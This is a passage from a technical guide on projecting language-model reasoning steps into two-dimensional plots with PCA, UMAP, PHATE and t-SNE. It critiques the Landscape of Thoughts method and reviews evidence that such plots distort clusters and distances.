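w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance, ρᵢ is the distance from step i to its nearest neighbour, and the software sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. The links from i to j and from j to i may have different weights. If the weights are a and b, the combined weight is a + b − ab, so 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6.

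Subtracting ρᵢ means that the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. A step that resembles nothing else in the collection therefore has as strong a link to its nearest neighbour as a step in a dense cluster does. Anyone looking for unusual steps should measure each step's distance to its nearest neighbour in the original space and not rely on the plot.

For the layout, the software computes a closeness for each pair of dots, vᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b are now two constants that set the shape of the curve. It then reduces the cross-entropy between the graph and the plot:

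Σ [ w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Calculating the push for every pair would take too long, so the software calculates it for only a random sample. It normally starts from a layout derived from the graph, which makes the result more stable than a random start would.

The user's main choice is the number of neighbours, k. Small values show fine detail but tend to break the data into many pieces, and increasing k shows more of the broad shape at the expense of that detail. When McInnes and colleagues used random points from a solid cube, low values of k produced visible structure from the noise, although the cube has no finer structure.

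The minimum distance controls how tightly the dots can pack, through the parameters a and b. McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic". So a cluster may look compact only because the user chose a small value.

The distance measure is also a choice. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* used cosine distance for hidden states so that very long vectors could not dominate. It went back to PCA to show the shape of the position curve, because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes.

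UMAP's running time grows roughly with the number of points to the power 1.14, according to measurements that McInnes and colleagues cite. Projecting ten times as many steps therefore takes about 14 times as long with UMAP, compared with 100 times as long with standard t-SNE.

### PHATE

Moon and colleagues designed PHATE, short for "potential of heat diffusion for affinity-based transition embedding", mainly for biological data, where researchers often want to follow gradual changes such as the development of a cell. This makes it an obvious candidate for reasoning, which also proceeds in stages. Like UMAP, it starts from neighbours. *Archetypal Analysis and DEA Model, Their Application on Financial Data* gives the formula for the similarity between two points x and y:

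K(x, y) = ½ exp(−(‖x − y‖ / εₖ(x))^α) + ½ exp(−(‖x − y‖ / εₖ(y))^α)

Here εₖ(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, and α, the decay, controls how sharply the similarity drops. *Analysis of the microglia transcriptome across the human lifespan* lists the defaults as k = 5 and α = 40. This decay makes the cutoff at the edge of each neighbourhood nearly sharp, so a point at 0.9 times the distance εₖ contributes almost the full amount and a point at 1.1 times that distance contributes practically nothing.

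The software then divides each row of similarities by its sum, which gives a table P of probabilities for a random walk that hops from step to step. The matrix power Pᵗ gives the probabilities after t hops. Suppose that steps A and C are both neighbours of B but not of each other, and that on each hop the walk is equally likely to stay where it is or move to any one of the neighbours. From A, the walk cannot reach C in one hop, but it can get there through B in two, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

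Finally, the software compares where walks from different steps end up:

D(x, y) = ‖log Pᵗ(x, ·) − log Pᵗ(y, ·)‖

Two steps are close if walks from them have similar chances of reaching each of the other steps. Finally, metric multidimensional scaling arranges the dots so that the distances between them match D as closely as possible.

The number of hops, t, determines how much the plot smooths the data. The software can choose t automatically, but more hops blur small detours, and a brief wrong turn in the reasoning may be what the viewer is looking for, so drawing several versions with different settings is worthwhile. *Deep learning-based physiological risk stratification in night-shift hospital workers* reports trying 10, 30 and 50 hops with decays of 20, 40 and 80, and keeping settings under which the structure remained stable.

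Sources differ on whether paths need PHATE. *Cell cycle controls long-range calcium signaling in the regenerating epidermis* prefers it, saying that UMAP and t-SNE "tend to shatter trajectory structure", while Duraipandian and colleagues describe UMAP as well suited to continuous trajectories. Both are brief remarks in descriptions of method, and neither is backed by a comparison on reasoning steps. A builder who sees a path break into pieces under UMAP should check whether it also breaks under PHATE and whether the break matches a long move in the original space. PHATE may also make the opposite error and draw a smooth curve through data that have none.

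Two related methods do use the order of the steps. *Deep multimodal representations and classification of first-episode psychosis via live face processing* describes T-PHATE, which adds information about how similar the data are from one moment to the next. A smooth path in a T-PHATE plot is weaker evidence of gradual reasoning, because the method itself draws successive steps together. Duraipandian and colleagues also tried dynamic mode decomposition, which looks for a single matrix A that, multiplied by any state, roughly gives the next one. The method's two leading patterns serve as the axes.

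### Keeping plots comparable

If the software fits a new projection to each week's runs, the plots may differ even when the agent behaves the same way. PCA can flip an axis, which mirrors the plot, and t-SNE starts from new random positions. The directions of greatest variance may also change because the tasks were different.

With PCA, the solution is to fit once, save μ, v₁ and v₂, and apply them to every later set of runs. The axis limits should also stay the same, because otherwise the software will scale up a small cloud of points until it looks like a big one. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* recommends both practices for comparing experiments that differ only slightly.

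Saved axes cannot show a new kind of variation. In the three-coordinate example, a later step at (1, 1, 30) would land at (1, 1), among perfectly ordinary dots, although it is far from every earlier step. The missing distance is easy to calculate:

r = √( ‖x − μ‖² − ‖y‖² )

Here y is the position in the plot. The value of r is 30 for this step and 1 for every step in the original set. If r grows from one week to the next, the axes are out of date.

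Another way is to fit the projection to old and new data together. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (Cui, Long et al., 2026) does this for models that reason about images in hidden states. It fits PCA jointly to three sets of vectors: final-layer states from the original model, states from the model after training, and the starting vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. It then plots each run on the first two components to show whether the run stays near the original model's states or near the vocabulary vectors. The states of two earlier methods lay visibly apart from those of the original model. Projecting onto principal components cannot move points farther apart, so that separation also exists in the original space. An overlap would have been much weaker evidence of similarity.

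In a joint fit, the difference between the sets can determine one of the axes. Two sets of equal size whose averages are 10 apart add 10²/4 = 25 to the variance along the line between them. In the example with variances of 9, 4 and 1, that line would become the first axis, and the plot would lose the second coordinate as well as the third. The effect depends on the relative sizes of the sets. If one set made up only 5 per cent of the vectors, the same gap would add 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, and the line would become only the second axis. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 entries and may easily outnumber the steps, so it is sensible to take equal numbers from each set or to weight the sets equally.

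### Adding a step while the run is under way

A live plot has to place each new step without moving the earlier ones. With PCA, the software subtracts the saved average from the new step's vector and multiplies the result by the saved directions. This takes almost no time and leaves the earlier dots in place. The same is true of a probe axis. The builder should fit the axes to finished runs beforehand, because the first few steps of a single run are a poor guide to the directions in which later steps will vary.

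UMAP can also accept new points. The software finds the new step's nearest neighbours among the old steps, places the dot near theirs, and adjusts its position while the old dots stay fixed. Even a step unlike any earlier one gets a position, and it may land in a familiar cluster. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* fitted UMAP to 100,000 hidden states and then placed 500,000 others. A larger reference set is not always better. Some of the paper's LLaMa plots contained a few extreme outliers that squeezed everything else into a small area, and fitting to 500,000 states made this worse. A full day of adjusting the settings did not fix it.

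*Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) covers two versions of UMAP that can add new steps to an existing plot. Parametric UMAP trains a neural network to compute positions, so a new step needs only one pass through the network. Progressive UMAP handles data that arrive in a stream.

The original t-SNE algorithm has no rule for placing new points. Running it again with the new step included may move every dot, and starting from the old positions reduces this movement but doesn't prevent it. A rough alternative is to find the new step's nearest neighbours in the original space and place its dot at the average of their positions on the plot, which is good enough to show which earlier steps it resembles. PHATE has a similar problem because each new step changes the random walk. For a plot that people watch during a run, PCA with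 saved axes is the safest default, and colouring each dot by r can make unfamiliar steps stand out.

The table matches common questions to methods and gives the setting that most deserves a second try.

| Question | Method | Setting to vary |
|---|---|---|
| What are the largest differences among the steps? | PCA | The pair of components; vectors with and without their lengths |
| Do right and wrong runs differ in a known respect? | Probe axis, drawn with new runs | The problems held out; the layer |
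| Which steps resemble one another, among a few thousand? | t-SNE | Perplexity, from 5 to 50 |
| Which steps resemble one another, among many thousands? | UMAP | Number of neighbours first, then minimum distance |
| Do the runs pass gradually from one stage to another? | PHATE | Number of hops t; decay |
| Has a new model or prompt changed the runs? | PCA with saved or joint axes | The reference set and its share of the data |
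| Where is the current run now? | PCA with saved axes | The finished runs used for the fit |

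## Placing steps by their distance from possible answers

Landscape of Thoughts, by Zhou and colleagues, uses the fixed set of possible answers to a multiple-choice question as reference points. It places each reasoning step according to how strongly the model favours each answer at that stage, so a run appears as a path that moves among the answers and ends near one of them.

### Scoring every option after every step

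The method cuts a run into thoughts, usually sentences. The state sᵢ is the question together with the first i thoughts, so s₀ is the question alone. After each thought, the model that wrote the run computes a distance to each of the k answer options, and these distances form the step vector:

sᵢ = [d(sᵢ, c₁), d(sᵢ, c₂), …, d(sᵢ, cₖ)]  (1)

d(sᵢ, cⱼ) = p(cⱼ | sᵢ)^(−1/|cⱼ|)  (2)

Here p(cⱼ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the text of option j as the continuation of state i, and |cⱼ| is the number of tokens in that option. The result is the option's perplexity, which is different from the t-SNE setting of the same name. Its lowest possible value is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1. The exponent stops long options from looking unlikely just because they are long. For example, an option of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a total probability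 of 1/16 and a perplexity of 4. An option of four tokens with probability 0.25 each has a total probability of 1/256 but the same perplexity.

The software then divides each of the k distances by their sum. In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues use a question about a class of 35 students with an average height of 180 cm. Seven students leave, seven others join, and the model has to choose the new average from 204.6, 404.6, 224.6, 184.0 and 256.6. The right answer is 184.0, but in one run shown in the slides, the model makes several arithmetic errors and picks 256.6. If the perplexity partway through a run is 2 for the right answer and 4, 4, 5 and 5 for the others, the sum is 20 and the scaled distances are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25.

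These distances measure how well each option fits as the next piece of text, which can differ from the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Language models tend to repeat recent text, so the distance to 204.6 may shrink just after the model writes "It cannot be 204.6". Options also start at different distances, because a common phrase has a lower perplexity than an odd one whatever the question. Dividing each distance by its value at s₀ would reduce the effect of this difference.

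### Anchors and the shared plot

Each answer option also needs a vector, which becomes its anchor on the plot:

cⱼ = (1/k) [1(j ≠ 1), …, 1(j ≠ k)]  (3)

The expression 1(j ≠ 1) equals 1 if j is not 1, and 0 otherwise. With five options, the anchor for the first option is (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so that option is at zero distance from itself and the same distance from each of the others.

To show many questions in one plot, the software reorders the options so that the correct answer always comes first. It puts the step vectors from all the questions into one table with the k anchors, runs t-SNE on the whole table, and smooths the dots into a density map for each fifth of the run. Correct runs appear in blue and incorrect runs in red. On Zhou and colleagues' project page, hovering over a dot shows the reasoning text.

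The reordering gives the first anchor the same meaning for every question. The other anchors have no shared meaning, since the third option in one question is unrelated to the third option in another. Zhou and colleagues reply that they compare patterns of belief, such as strong confidence in one option or hesitation between two, not the content of the options. That is reasonable, but the reordering still affects how the plot looks. Right runs all move toward one anchor while wrong runs split among four, so the blue area will look more concentrated at the end even if wrong runs settle on an answer just as firmly.

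Equation 3, as printed, also misplaces the anchors slightly. The scaled distances in a step vector add up to 1, but the numbers in an anchor add up to (k − 1)/k. This does little harm when there are five options, but it matters more when there are two. The first anchor is then (0, 0.5), while the step vector approaches (0, 1) as the model becomes completely confident in the first option. The step vector nearest to the anchor is (0.25, 0.75), so a moderately confident step lies closer to that anchor than a fully confident one. Dividing by k − 1 instead of k would correct this.

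Questions with two options have a more basic problem, which is that all the steps lie on a straight line. The distances add up to 1, so a vector such as (0.3, 0.7) contains only one independent number. t-SNE can still spread the dots over the page, but any structure in the second dimension is an artefact. This affects the plots that Zhou and colleagues made for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. A chart of the distance to the correct answer against the step number would show everything in these vectors. With three options, all the steps fit in a flat triangle, which can also be drawn without t-SNE, so a two-dimensional plot has to leave out information only when there are four or more options.

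### Consistency and uncertainty

Two further measures use the scaled distances directly:

Consistency(sᵢ) = 1 if the closest option at step i is also the closest at the last step, and 0 otherwise

Uncertainty(sᵢ) = −Σ d log d, summed over the k scaled distances

Consistency, averaged over a run, is the share of steps at which the model already favours its final choice. Uncertainty is an entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. Entropy describes uncertainty well when the shares are probabilities, but here they are distances. The table gives this entropy for two invented states, along with the entropy calculated from the reciprocals of the perplexities, which gives likely options large shares.

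| Perplexities of the five options | What the model favours | Entropy of distances | Entropy of reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 10, 10, 10, 10 | One clear favourite | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 50 | Four options tied | 0.59 | 1.43 |

The published measure ranks the two states the wrong way round. With five options, the maximum is 1.61, and the score is still about 1.39 when the model is certain of one answer and the other four are equally unlikely. Low values occur only when one or a few options are much less likely than the rest. The problem disappears with two options, because taking reciprocals only swaps their shares.

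This makes one of the findings hard to interpret. Average uncertainty tends to rise during a run and dips slightly in the last fifth. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the model explores several answers before it commits. But a run that was settling on an answer by moving from the second state in the table to the first would also show a rise, from 0.59 to 1.47. Recomputing the curve from reciprocals would show which is happening.

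The researchers also record the perplexity of each thought, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model that wrote it. Perplexity rises during a run too. Their explanation is that early thoughts often consist of stock phrases such as "Let us think step by step", while later ones contain specific numbers and names.

### Wrong runs that settle early

The main experiment uses 50 questions chosen at random from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems with five options each. The researchers sampled ten runs per question from four Llama models. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, answered 15.8 per cent correctly, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters reached 42.0, 53.2 and 84.4 per cent.

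The best-known finding is that, in the plots, wrong runs usually gather near a wrong answer 20 to 40 per cent of the way through, whereas right runs gather near the correct answer only in the last fifth. Runs from larger models also appear to move more directly towards the right answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that these findings are compatible, because the first comes from comparing right and wrong runs of the same model and the second from comparing different models.

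To test the early settling, they fitted a line to the logarithm of the distance at each step:

log dᵢ ≈ α + βi

The distance changes by a factor of e^β per step, so a value below 1 means the run is getting closer. The table gives the results for four ways of prompting the 70-billion-parameter model. Least-to-most prompting divides a problem into simpler ones. Tree of thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search explore several branches of reasoning. The last column measures how directly a run crosses the plot.

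| Method | Accuracy | e^β, right runs | e^β, wrong runs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.4% | 1.026 | 0.975 | 0.322 |
| Least-to-most | 82.2% | 1.026 | 0.989 | 0.224 |
| Tree of thoughts | 81.6% | 1.004 | 0.987 | 0.205 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 75.8% | 1.002 | 0.985 | 0.198 |

The difference between right and wrong runs is in the same direction for all four methods, with a p-value of 0.008. The values for right runs are all above 1, so on this measure right runs move slightly away rather than converging slowly. Over 13 steps, about the average for this model, a factor of 1.026 per step increases the distance by about 40 per cent, while 0.975 reduces it by about 28 per cent.

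It is unclear what these runs are approaching or leaving, because the paper variously defines the distance as the distance to the final answer, to the run's own last state, and to the correct answer. If it is the distance to the correct answer, the figures mean that wrong runs move towards the correct answer, which contradicts the finding. If it is the distance to the run's own last state, the final value is zero and has no logarithm, so the fit must leave it out. The p-value is evidence that right and wrong runs differ, but how they differ depends on which definition the researchers used.

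The consistency results are also hard to reconcile with early settling. A run that settles early should favour its final answer for most of its length and therefore score high on consistency, yet the researchers report lower consistency for wrong runs than for right ones. They also write that failed runs "remain highly consistent around a wrong option". Both statements could be true if wrong runs stay in one region of the plot while the favoured option keeps switching between nearly tied options. One could check this by counting the switches.

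High consistency isn't a sign of good reasoning. As a control, Zhou and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model generate random thoughts and joined them into chains of 2 to 32 thoughts. Consistency in these chains ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 when the final answer was correct and from 0.79 to 0.92 when it was not. Real runs on AQuA averaged 0.40 to 0.51, depending on the model. The random chains were probably more consistent because random text, unlike real reasoning, doesn't change the model's initial preference.

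The paper also claims that consistency increases with model size, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the largest model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the three smaller models scored 0.40, 0.41 and 0.41, and the largest scored 0.55. On AQuA, the averages from smallest to largest were 0.51, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.51, so the smallest model tied with the largest.

Single runs can be easier to interpret than averages. In one AQuA question, a shop marks an appliance up by 60 per cent over wholesale cost, then sells it for 20 per cent below the marked price. The sale price is 28 per cent above cost, option B. The 8-billion-parameter model worked this out at its eleventh thought, when its distance from the correct answer fell to 0.077. At the thirteenth, it wrote that the answer was C, 36 per cent, and the distance rose to 0.182. A jump at the end would stand out on a plot, and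 a reader could then see from the text that the model had calculated correctly but chosen the wrong letter. Only 9 of the 500 runs came close to the correct answer and then ended at a wrong one.

### Measurements that depend on the projection

In a reply to criticism of their use of t-SNE, Zhou and colleagues discuss their findings on consistency, uncertainty and convergence and write that "None of these results relies on any geometric property of the 2D representations". Consistency and uncertainty do come straight from the k distances. Speed, which they use to support the link between direct runs and accuracy, does not:

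speed = ‖s̄ₙ − s̄₀‖ / Σ ‖s̄ⱼ − s̄ⱼ₋₁‖

Each s̄ is a position on the t-SNE plot. The formula divides the straight-line distance from start to finish by the length of the path, so a straight run scores 1. Because t-SNE can stretch or shrink long distances, the ratio may change with t-SNE's settings or random starting positions. Computing the ratio from the original k distances would be just as easy and avoid this problem.

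The researchers report a strong correlation between speed and accuracy, with a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. The four pairs of values in the table above have a correlation of 0.72, which for only four points gives a p-value of about 0.28. The reported p-value must come from other data, which the appendix does not describe. Speed also depends on the number of steps. In a random walk of n equal steps, it is roughly 1/√n, or about 0.32 for 10 steps and 0.20 for 25. The speeds in the table fall within this range. A method could therefore score lower just because it writes more steps.

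A better defence is that the plots look much the same when the researchers replace t-SNE with UMAP or PaCMAP, which also try to keep neighbours together. In all three, wrong runs gather early and right runs gather late. The pattern also holds when they cut the text at commas as well as full stops, merge neighbouring thoughts, swap the order of the options, or sample between 10 and 50 runs per question. They see similar behaviour in two Qwen models. These checks make it unlikely that t-SNE alone produced the pattern. But they can't rule out a fault in the distances, because every projection starts from the same ones.

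Comparisons between datasets are weaker. Zhou and colleagues conclude that AQuA, MMLU and StrategyQA have similar plots because all three require several steps of reasoning, while CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, looks different. But on their measure of overlap between density maps, where 1 means identical, StrategyQA overlaps more with CommonsenseQA (0.889) than with MMLU (0.870), which does not fit this grouping. Each dataset also has its own t-SNE plot, so the same position can mean different things in different plots.

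### Predicting which runs are right

If right and wrong runs move differently, a program should be able to tell them apart from their distances. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict whether a run is correct. Its inputs are the k distances and the consistency value at each step. They trained it on runs from 20 questions per dataset and used its output, f, to weight the votes of several runs on a new question:

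final answer = the option c with the largest Σ 1(run i chose c) · f(run i)

This verifier improved on unweighted voting by 0 to 5 percentage points across 16 combinations of model and prompting method, with ten runs per question on AQuA. For chain of thought, accuracy rose from 46 to 51 per cent with the 3-billion-parameter model but only from 72 to 73 per cent with the largest. These gains are small, since each question in the 50-question test set accounts for two percentage points.

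The verifier sometimes works on data unlike its training data. One trained on AQuA improved accuracy on StrategyQA by 4.5 points, and one trained on runs from the largest model improved the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.5 points. Of the 12 transfers between different datasets, 4 improved accuracy and 8 made no difference. The paper does not explain how a forest trained on five distances per step can handle yes/no questions, which provide only two. In its tests of separate inputs, the paper refers to "2D information" instead of distances, so the verifier may have used positions on the plot. Every step would then have the same number of inputs, but the verifier would depend on the projection.

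Its most striking result concerns StrategyQA, where accuracy passes 65 per cent with the verifier and stays around 30 per cent with ordinary voting. An appendix identifies the model as Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and gives these figures for versions of the verifier with different inputs:

| Runs per question | Consistency only | 2D information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
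| 10 | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| 20 | 32% | 30% | 46% |
| 30 | 32% | 36% | 56% |
| 40 | 32% | 34% | 68% |
| 50 | 32% | 30% | 66% |

The baseline is oddly low, because guessing on yes/no questions gives about 50 per cent. Voting is not the cause, since the model scores 32 per cent with a single run, and the paper doesn't explain the result. Perhaps many runs ended without a readable "yes" or "no" and were counted as wrong, or perhaps the recorded answers are systematically skewed towards the wrong option, for instance because they were matched to the options incorrectly.

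In the latter case, reversing every answer would raise accuracy from 32 to 68 per cent, the same as the verifier's best result. A weighted vote can reverse the majority only if at least one run gave the other answer, which is more likely with more runs. This would fit the slow improvement in the table, but it does not prove that the vote was reversing answers. The result should therefore count as an improvement over chance, from 50 to 68 per cent, and with 50 questions even that has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

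The correct answer may also have leaked to the verifier through the order of the distances. In the vectors used for the plots, the distance to the correct answer always comes first. If the verifier's test data had the same order, it could recognise a correct run by checking whether the first number was the smallest at the end. The paper does not state which order was used in testing. The small gains on AQuA are evidence against a complete leak, since a verifier that exploited one should pick out correct runs almost perfectly. Shuffling the options before training and testing would settle whether the order gave away the answer.

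### What the method requires

Landscape of Thoughts needs the correct answer, both to place it first among the options and to colour the runs. Benchmarks include that answer, but needing it limits the method's use on new problems. Without it, a builder can still plot the runs for a single question with the options in their original order, which shows what the model favours but not whether it is right. The researchers suggest using the verifier to abandon poor branches during a search, which would require its inputs to work without the correct answer too.

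The method also needs a set of answer options and a model that provides the probability of any given text. Zhou and colleagues exclude GPT-4 and Gemini because those models don't provide such probabilities.

The number of scorings is the number of steps times the number of options, so a run of 50 steps with five options needs 250. The AQuA plot for the largest model, with 500 runs of about 13.6 thoughts each, needs about 34,000. Software can reduce the computation by storing the model's results for the text so far, which is the same for every option. A reward model, a separate model trained to judge reasoning, typically needs only one call for a whole run, but someone has to train it first.

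### Open-ended tasks and code

When a task has no answer options, someone has to invent them. For the mathematics collections MATH and GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three plausible wrong answers to each problem and removed the trivial ones by hand. Wrong runs approached a wrong answer 60 to 80 per cent of the way through, and right runs converged in the last fifth. The researchers consider this a replication of their multiple-choice result, but wrong runs had settled much earlier in that work, 20 to 40 per cent of the way through, and the gap between right and wrong runs had been much larger.

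If the invented wrong answers are implausible, the model will rule them out immediately and every run will seem to head for the right answer. The researchers also propose turning each problem into a yes/no question, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?". This avoids implausible options but reduces the vectors to a line. The vectors also lie on a line in their plots for StrongReject, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, because they used only two options, true and false. They also suggest, but have not tried, sampling many runs, grouping the final answers by meaning, and using the groups as anchors.

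Code is harder still, because many different programs can solve the same task. The proposal is to sample several programs, group them by how many tests they pass, cluster the text embeddings within each group, and use the cluster centres as anchors for correct and incorrect solutions. But a cluster centre is a list of numbers, so it has no tokens whose probability a model could compute. A builder could instead use the sampled program closest to each centre. Scoring a long program after every step would take far more compute than scoring a numeric answer, and the perplexity might reflect coding style more than correctness.

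### Reasoning written after the choice

A model may settle on an answer at once and then write reasoning that leads to it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their measures could help identify such runs. They mention two possible thresholds, confidence above 80 per cent within the first 10 per cent of steps and consistency above 60 per cent over the whole run. They have not tested the idea and note that it would require reliable examples of such reasoning.

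It would also require a better measure of confidence, since the published uncertainty stays high even when the model strongly favours one answer. Shares based on reciprocals of perplexity work better but still depend on the wording and number of the options. In the invented state with perplexities of 1.1, 10, 10, 10 and 10, the favourite's share is only 69 per cent, so an 80 per cent threshold would miss it. An early and stable preference can also mean just that the question is easy. Testing whether the written steps contributed to the answer would require changing or removing some of them and checking whether the answer changes.

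## Checking whether a visible pattern is real

If the failed runs of a coding agent gather in one corner of a plot, the model may have reasoned differently in those runs, the runs may have been longer, or the projection may have created a cluster that does not exist in the step vectors. Similarly, a run that drifts at random can produce a smooth curve that looks purposeful.

### Sizes, gaps and false clusters

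In a Distill article, t-SNE drew two clusters at about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other. This happened because t-SNE sets a separate neighborhood width, σ, for each point, which evens out differences in spread. A tight cluster of failed runs on a t-SNE plot therefore isn't evidence that those runs closely resemble each other. The average distance between them in the original space would show whether they do.

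Gaps between clusters are no more reliable. In another of Distill's experiments, three clusters had 50 points each, and one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the plot showed this correctly, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities Distill tried gave a good result. Someone who doesn't already know the true distances can't tell from the plot which perplexity is right.

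Some clusters in a plot are pure noise. A Distill article used t-SNE to plot 500 random points in 100 dimensions, with no groups among them. The points formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2, but the clumps disappeared at a perplexity of 30.

Even real clusters may be much weaker than they look, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show. Their proof depends on a simple property of the formula for neighbour probabilities. If every squared distance d² grows by the same constant C, each term becomes:

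exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the same for all the neighbours of a step, so it cancels when the software divides by the sum. The probabilities, and therefore the possible plots, stay the same. For example, if the members of two groups are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups, adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.6 and 31.8. Members of different groups are then only 0.4 per cent further apart than members of the same group, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same picture.

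The silhouette score measures the difference. For each point it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the point's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. In the example it falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Such a low score means that the wide white gap on the plot greatly exaggerates the separation between the groups. It does not prove that the groups are imaginary, because the order of each point's neighbours has not changed. Anyone who claims that right and wrong runs are "far apart" should compute the score from the original vectors.

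Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single point at the average of two high-dimensional clusters can destroy the clusters in a t-SNE plot. In high dimensions, random points lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their common centre, so the added point can become the nearest neighbour of every other point. It is therefore better not to add the average step to a t-SNE fit as a reference dot.

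t-SNE can also hide extreme outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that it cannot draw one dot far away from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers in ordinary clusters. Anyone looking for unusual steps should therefore search the original space, as with UMAP.

### How many neighbours survive

Biologists have argued for years over whether such plots are worth making. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They measured the difference by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of distinct neighbours that appear in both lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 members, so the plots typically kept fewer than half of the neighbours.

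Paths also changed when Chari and Pachter raised the number of neighbours from 17 to 50. Arrows meant to show cell development lost connections, pointed in wrong directions, or suggested new routes. When they placed uniformly distributed random points on a UMAP plot already fitted to real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. New steps added to a saved UMAP plot could likewise take on the structure of the steps it was fitted to.

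They trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, which compare distances between and within cell types, the elephant represented the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those numbers but objected to the measures, because t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve distances. They used two measures based on neighbours instead. Recall is the share of a dot's ten nearest neighbours on the plot that are also among its ten nearest in the original space. Accuracy is how often you can correctly predict a dot's cell type from its neighbours on the plot.

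| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 15 to 40% | Under 5% |
| Accuracy | Over 90% | Under 62% |

So the plots replace most of a cell's exact neighbours, but usually with cells of the same type. The elephant plot does not keep cell types together, so Lause and colleagues have the better argument on this point. However, the plots may not work as well for reasoning, because cell types differ strongly in the data, whereas a right and a wrong answer to the same problem may differ only slightly. A plot that replaces exact neighbours with approximate ones could lose that difference.

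The two sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should take measurements from them. Chari and Pachter call the plots counter-productive for exploration, but Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses that the user then checks in the original data. Using a plot to choose which runs to read is exploration in this sense, and a misleading cluster wastes only some reading time. Before publishing the cluster as a finding about the model, the user would need to check it in the original data.

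Two standard measures separate the errors that a plot can make. Trustworthiness falls when the plot puts strangers next to each other, and continuity falls when it pulls neighbours apart. For n points and neighbourhoods of size k, where k is well below n/2, trustworthiness is:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (rᵢⱼ − k)

The sum covers every false neighbour, a dot j that is among the k nearest to dot i on the plot but not in the original space. The rank rᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the nearest to i in the original space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Continuity uses the same formula with the plot and the original space swapped. With six steps and k = 1, the factor in front of the sum is 1/24. If the plot has only one false neighbour, and it ranks fourth in the original space, the trustworthiness is 1 − (4 − 1)/24, or 0.875.

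A random arrangement of many dots scores about 0.5 on both measures, so 0.6 is a poor result. Recall for a random arrangement is about k/(n − 1), or 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,000 dots. In plots of reasoning, successive steps of one run are often each other's nearest neighbours, which can raise all these scores. If the claim is about similarities between runs, leaving out neighbours from the same run gives a less misleading figure.

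Colouring right and wrong runs differently on a t-SNE or UMAP plot, and then judging how far apart the colours are, is a use that Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, class as unsuitable. On their reading of earlier evaluations, the two methods suit the search for neighbours, clusters and outliers. They show reasonably well whether classes mix, but they exaggerate the distance between them. PCA is better for comparing distances, densities and the separation of classes. (The advice on outliers sits awkwardly with the proof by Bergam and colleagues, though a plot may set a mild outlier apart from a cluster and still fail with an extreme one.)

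Warnings alone have not changed practice much. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They found that misuse persisted after well-known guides to both methods were published. About 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection. Three of 12 practitioners interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize another method.

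### Patterns that survive a new seed

t-SNE and UMAP use random numbers, so an obvious precaution is to run them again with a different seed, the number that starts the random sequence. A pattern that disappears is suspect, but one that stays may still be false.

Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On one dataset made of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a three-dimensional cloud of random points, UMAP produced meaningless dense and sparse areas that were nearly the same in every run. Any random sample has a few crowded spots by chance. A new seed has little effect on the resulting areas in the plot because the data, and therefore the links between nearest neighbours, stay the same.

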